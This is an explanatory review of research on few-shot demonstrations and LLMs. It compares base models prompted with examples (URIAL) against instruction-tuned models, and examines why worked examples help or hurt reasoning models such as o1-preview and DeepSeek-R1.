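Fu and colleagues saw that demonstrations made little difference to ChatGPT's performance and inferred that it had lost nearly all of its in-context learning ability. But demonstrations can make little difference because the model already does the task well, because it doesn't use them, or because they hurt as much as they help.

Suppose a tester gives three tuned models a sentiment task with two labels, so guessing would score 50%. These accuracies (in per cent) are invented:

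| Demonstrations are | None in prompt | Eight, normal labels | Eight, arbitrary labels | Unrelated text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 95 | 96 | 91 | 95 |
| Ignored | 78 | 78 | 50 | 78 |
| Harmful | 95 | 90 | 88 | 95 |

With normal labels, the demonstrations change the scores by +1, 0 and −5 points, and on a small test set all three changes could look like noise. Arbitrary labels help distinguish a model that ignores the demonstrations from one that doesn't need them, because a model can learn these labels only from the prompt. The unrelated text tests whether a longer prompt alone lowers the score. In the last row, the score stays at 95 with unrelated text, so something in the demonstrations themselves must cause the drop.

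If a tuned model scores 78% both with and without demonstrations, the demonstrations may just contain nothing useful for the other 22% of questions. Giving the same prompt to the base model helps check this, because a gain for the base model shows that the demonstrations were informative. A model that can learn arbitrary labels from demonstrations may also make no use of them when it already has an answer, which does the user little harm if that answer is usually right.

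Few-shot examples are, on average, redundant for Anthropic's larger RLHF models, but they hurt the performance of the T5 model that Longpre and colleagues tuned without few-shot prompts.

### Three examples in place of tuning

If tuning mostly teaches a model what demonstrations would otherwise show it, a few good demonstrations should turn a base model into a decent assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 questions and checked how highly the base model ranked each chosen token, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

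This supports the view that tuning is fairly superficial, but 8% of a 250-token reply is still about 20 tokens. The differences were also largest near the start of a reply. In a few-shot test with one-word answers, the first few tokens are the entire answer, so a change that hardly matters in a long reply could decide the score.

The researchers then wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains a general description of a good assistant and three fixed questions with answers. The answers open by restating the question in a friendly way, give details in a numbered list where suitable, and end with a summary. One question is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer combines sympathy, a warning and constructive advice. The examples are the same for every request, so they show the model a style of answering but not the particular task.

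The test set had 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The table gives the averages on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Base model | Base, no examples | Base with URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
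| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered a great deal. With plainly written examples, Llama-2 7B scored only 3.18, and with examples chosen for their similarity to each request it scored 3.72. Safety accounts for almost a third of URIAL's improvement over the prompt with no examples. The scoring may favour URIAL somewhat, because its examples imitate the layout of ChatGPT's answers and the judges were OpenAI's models. However, people agreed with 87.8% of the judges' comparisons. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, which they think may still be necessary for coding, maths and interactive agents.

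### URIAL on stronger models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Each cell gives the score for the first turn and then the second, for seven of their nine pairs:

| Model | Base with URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
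| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 5.86 | 7.31 / 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 / 5.55 | 8.06 / 7.21 |
| Llama-3 8B | 6.84 / 4.65 | 8.29 / 7.42 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 / 7.14 | 8.78 / 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

URIAL did better than tuning only on the first turn, and only for Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, which were both in the original study. From Llama-2 70B to Llama-3 70B, the first-turn score rose by 0.10 with URIAL and by 1.59 with tuning. URIAL's early success may therefore be due as much to weaker official tuning in 2023 as to the effectiveness of its three examples.

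Some of that success came from how the model picks its tokens. URIAL's developers always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned version did about equally well with any settings.

Zhao and colleagues put as many as 50 examples in the prompt for Mistral and more than 200 for Llama-3.1 8B, but first-turn scores stopped improving at 10 to 30. Searching for good examples worked better than adding more. Adding one well-chosen example to URIAL's three raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and adding three raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. Because the search selected examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself, the 7.61 and 7.81 are probably a little too high.

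URIAL was persistently weak on the second turn of a conversation. Its examples are all single exchanges, and adding more of them made second-turn answers worse. Replacing them with two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but the tuned model scored 7.73.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what the base model learned from the examples. Llama-3.1 8B scored 7.81 with six examples and 6.98 when they removed the questions and kept only the answers, so much of the benefit came from seeing what a good answer looks like. The model evidently also learned from how the questions and answers were paired. When they moved each answer to the next question, the score fell to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it got with no examples.

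A final experiment used the same examples either in the prompt or as training data. Prompting gave Llama-3.1 8B a higher first-turn score with 3 to 30 examples, and training caught up only with 2,000 or more. On the second turn, training was better at every number of examples, even though the training data contained only single exchanges. Prompting is therefore a good substitute for tuning when someone has a few examples and wants very similar answers, but a poor one when the conversation moves beyond what the examples cover.

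### Which tasks each model can solve

MT-Bench mostly measures how good an answer is, so it doesn't show whether tuning lets a model do anything the base model can't. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, addressed that question by tuning base models themselves. They tuned Llama-2 13B on 20,000 examples from 37 tasks in the Flan data, in three separate runs. Then they tested the tuned model without demonstrations, and its base model both with and without them, on 21 tasks. The table gives accuracy on six of these (in per cent):

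| Task | Guessing | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | Tuned, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| StoryCloze (endings to stories) | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| MNLI (inference, in the tuning data) | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |

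On SocialIQA, logical deduction and StoryCloze, tuning and demonstrations had almost the same effect. Neither helped with tracking shuffled objects. Across all the tasks, the scores of the tuned model and the prompted base model were significantly correlated. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report similar results for Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They conclude that tuning gives a model no fundamentally new abilities, and that tuned models could solve only tasks that base models could also solve from demonstrations.

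That last claim is about tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of unusual tests, and it would not hold if extended to QNLI. The tuned model scored well above chance on QNLI in all three runs (60 to 65%), while the base model with demonstrations scored close to chance. QNLI wasn't in the tuning data, though related inference tasks were. Better demonstrations might have helped the base model, but in this test only tuning raised accuracy well above chance. The correlation is also fairly weak evidence for a shared limit, because some tasks are easier than others for any model.

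Another of their experiments suggests how demonstrations could become redundant. They tuned a version of the model to write two examples of the task before giving its answer, and then gave those examples to the base model. The examples raised the base model's accuracy from 50.8% to 63.2% on StoryCloze and from 36.9% to 54.1% on SocialIQA. Real demonstrations worked better, but the tuned model could evidently infer from an instruction some of what they would have shown.

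### Maths problems with and without worked solutions

Maths problems used to provide the strongest evidence for using demonstrations with chain of thought. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether recent tuned models still benefit from these demonstrations. Their main models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, and the problems came from GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. Every prompt, including the zero-shot ones, contained an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

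Eight demonstrations seemed to help on GSM8K under the usual scoring program because they showed the models where to put the answer. The program took the last number in a reply as the answer, but models without demonstrations often put the answer in a box and then wrote something else. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box, the zero-shot scores rose above all the others.

They then tried several ways of choosing eight worked solutions as demonstrations for each problem. With the corrected scoring, the stronger models mostly did at least as well with no demonstrations. Weaker or older models, such as Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-2 7B, improved considerably with them, which supports the view that the stronger models had already learned what the demonstrations could teach.

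Cheng and colleagues go further and say that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations. When they replaced half of the words in the solutions with "XXX" or shuffled them, accuracy usually changed little. They also plotted the attention in Qwen2.5 7B and found little on the demonstrations. Neither result distinguishes ignored demonstrations from redundant ones, because garbling a solution that a model doesn't need won't lower its accuracy. The models did use something from the demonstrations, because the demonstrations changed the form of their answers.

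Their error counts also suggest that models don't ignore demonstrations. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1 8B's zero-shot and eight-shot scores differed by only one question. But it failed 92 questions only without demonstrations and 91 only with them, so the demonstrations changed the outcome for 183 of the 1,319 questions. Repeating the count with garbled demonstrations would show how many of these changes came from the demonstrations' content and how many from just having a different prompt.

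### Models trained to reason at length

The models in that study write out their reasoning when asked. Since late 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before every answer. DeepSeek's report on one such model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advises users to describe the problem and the output format without examples.

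The report gives no scores alongside this advice. Its results table lists one test with demonstrations, DROP. The final model was given three and scored an F1 of 92.2. That score doesn't show whether the demonstrations helped, but they can't have done much harm.

*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports a more careful test, using o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind. Nori and colleagues had earlier built Medprompt, which combines well-chosen demonstrations, chain of thought and a vote among several answers. With Medprompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions. o1-preview scored 96.0% with a plain prompt and no demonstrations.

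Nori and colleagues then tested the parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview, running each test three times because the model's answers vary. Voting helped on every benchmark. Five demonstrations significantly lowered accuracy on MedQA, and on the other medical benchmarks their effect was inconsistent but negative on average. The drop on MedQA means that the demonstrations did harm, since redundancy would explain only a flat score at 96%, where there was little left to gain.

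Examples don't always hurt performance, though. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.77% without examples to 91.29% with 30. This contradicts DeepSeek's claim that examples consistently hurt performance. Examples plausibly helped here because the line between four and five stars, unlike the answer to a maths problem, is a convention, which the model can learn from examples but can't derive by reasoning for longer.

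*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that reasoning models do better than other models of similar size when the prompt contains worked solutions. The paper suggests that their reasoning helps them interpret the examples. But this comparison uses few-shot scores, and reasoning models might have had the same lead without any examples.

### Distraction, short reasoning and format

Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused o1-preview, and note that OpenAI's guide warned against supplying too much retrieved text. If examples do distract the model from the question, more or longer ones should hurt performance more.

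*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) examines cases where demonstrations already did worse than plain chain of thought. In these cases, replacing random demonstrations with ones retrieved from the training problems lowered accuracy from 68.10% to 26.50%. The retrieved problems were harder and had much longer solutions, and the paper attributes the drop to both prompt length and distraction from the target problem. The size of the drop isn't typical, because the cases were selected for poor performance with demonstrations.

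*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of distraction. The researchers added distracting material to eight logic examples and shuffled the premises, but left the reasoning and answers correct. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5-14B lost 9.3% and Qwen2.5-72B lost 4.9%, while stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their results with clean examples. Distraction does hurt performance, then, but the effect seems to fade as models improve. Because the study compared cluttered examples with clean ones, it doesn't show whether clean examples were better than none.

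Another explanation is that the model copies reasoning that is too short. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on a maths competition during training, while its answers grew much longer. A demonstration with three lines of working could lead such a model to write three lines itself and lose some of that improvement. Cheng and colleagues suspect something similar in Ministral 8B, which seemed to copy the simplified reasoning in its examples.

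Examples with long reasoning can also hurt tuned models, which suggests that short reasoning is not the whole problem. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on R1's output) on a maths competition and very hard science questions. The models did worse with relevant examples containing long reasoning by R1 than with no examples, even though the distilled models had been trained on the same style of reasoning. Imitating short reasoning could still explain the harm from ordinary short examples, and a simple way to check would be to measure the length of the model's reasoning with and without them.

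The format of demonstrations could help or hurt a model. In the GSM8K tests, demonstrations helped because they led the models to put the answer where the scoring program looked. But a reasoning model is trained to use its own format. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on prompts with a single question and rewarded it for putting its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Demonstrations that give the answer right after the question conflict with that training and might lead the model to skip its reasoning. If so, presenting them differently would help, as it did when Li and Ni eliminated a drop in few-shot performance by supplying the examples as earlier chat turns.

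More than one of these explanations can be true, and all of them could apply to long worked solutions to maths problems. Short labelled examples, like the Amazon reviews, take up little space, contain no reasoning to copy and make the expected answer clear.

### Developers' advice and missing base models

DeepSeek advises users to start without examples and state the output format in words. According to Nori and colleagues, OpenAI advised that o1 users need not and should not ask for chain of thought, because the model already reasons by itself. Both pieces of advice concern early reasoning models, and neither distinguishes tasks that need a correct derivation from tasks that need a local convention. The sentiment results suggest that users should at least test examples for labels, house styles and other choices that the model cannot work out on its own.

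Such a test shows whether demonstrations help a particular model, but finding out whether tuning made the model worse at using them also requires testing its base model. OpenAI hasn't published the base model behind o1-preview, so outsiders know that demonstrations lowered o1-preview's MedQA score but can't tell whether the base model would have benefited more from them. GPT-4 is a partial exception because OpenAI gave Zhao and colleagues access to its base model through a research programme.

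DeepSeek has published R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so anyone with enough computing power can give both models the same few-shot prompts. But a recent base model is a less neutral baseline than GPT-3 was. *DeepSeek-R1* discloses that some of the web pages used for pretraining contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the data probably included many examples of written-out reasoning. A base model trained on so many assistants' answers may need demonstrations less even before tuning, which could be one reason why several of the base models tested by Munjal and colleagues gained nothing from eight examples on GSM8K.
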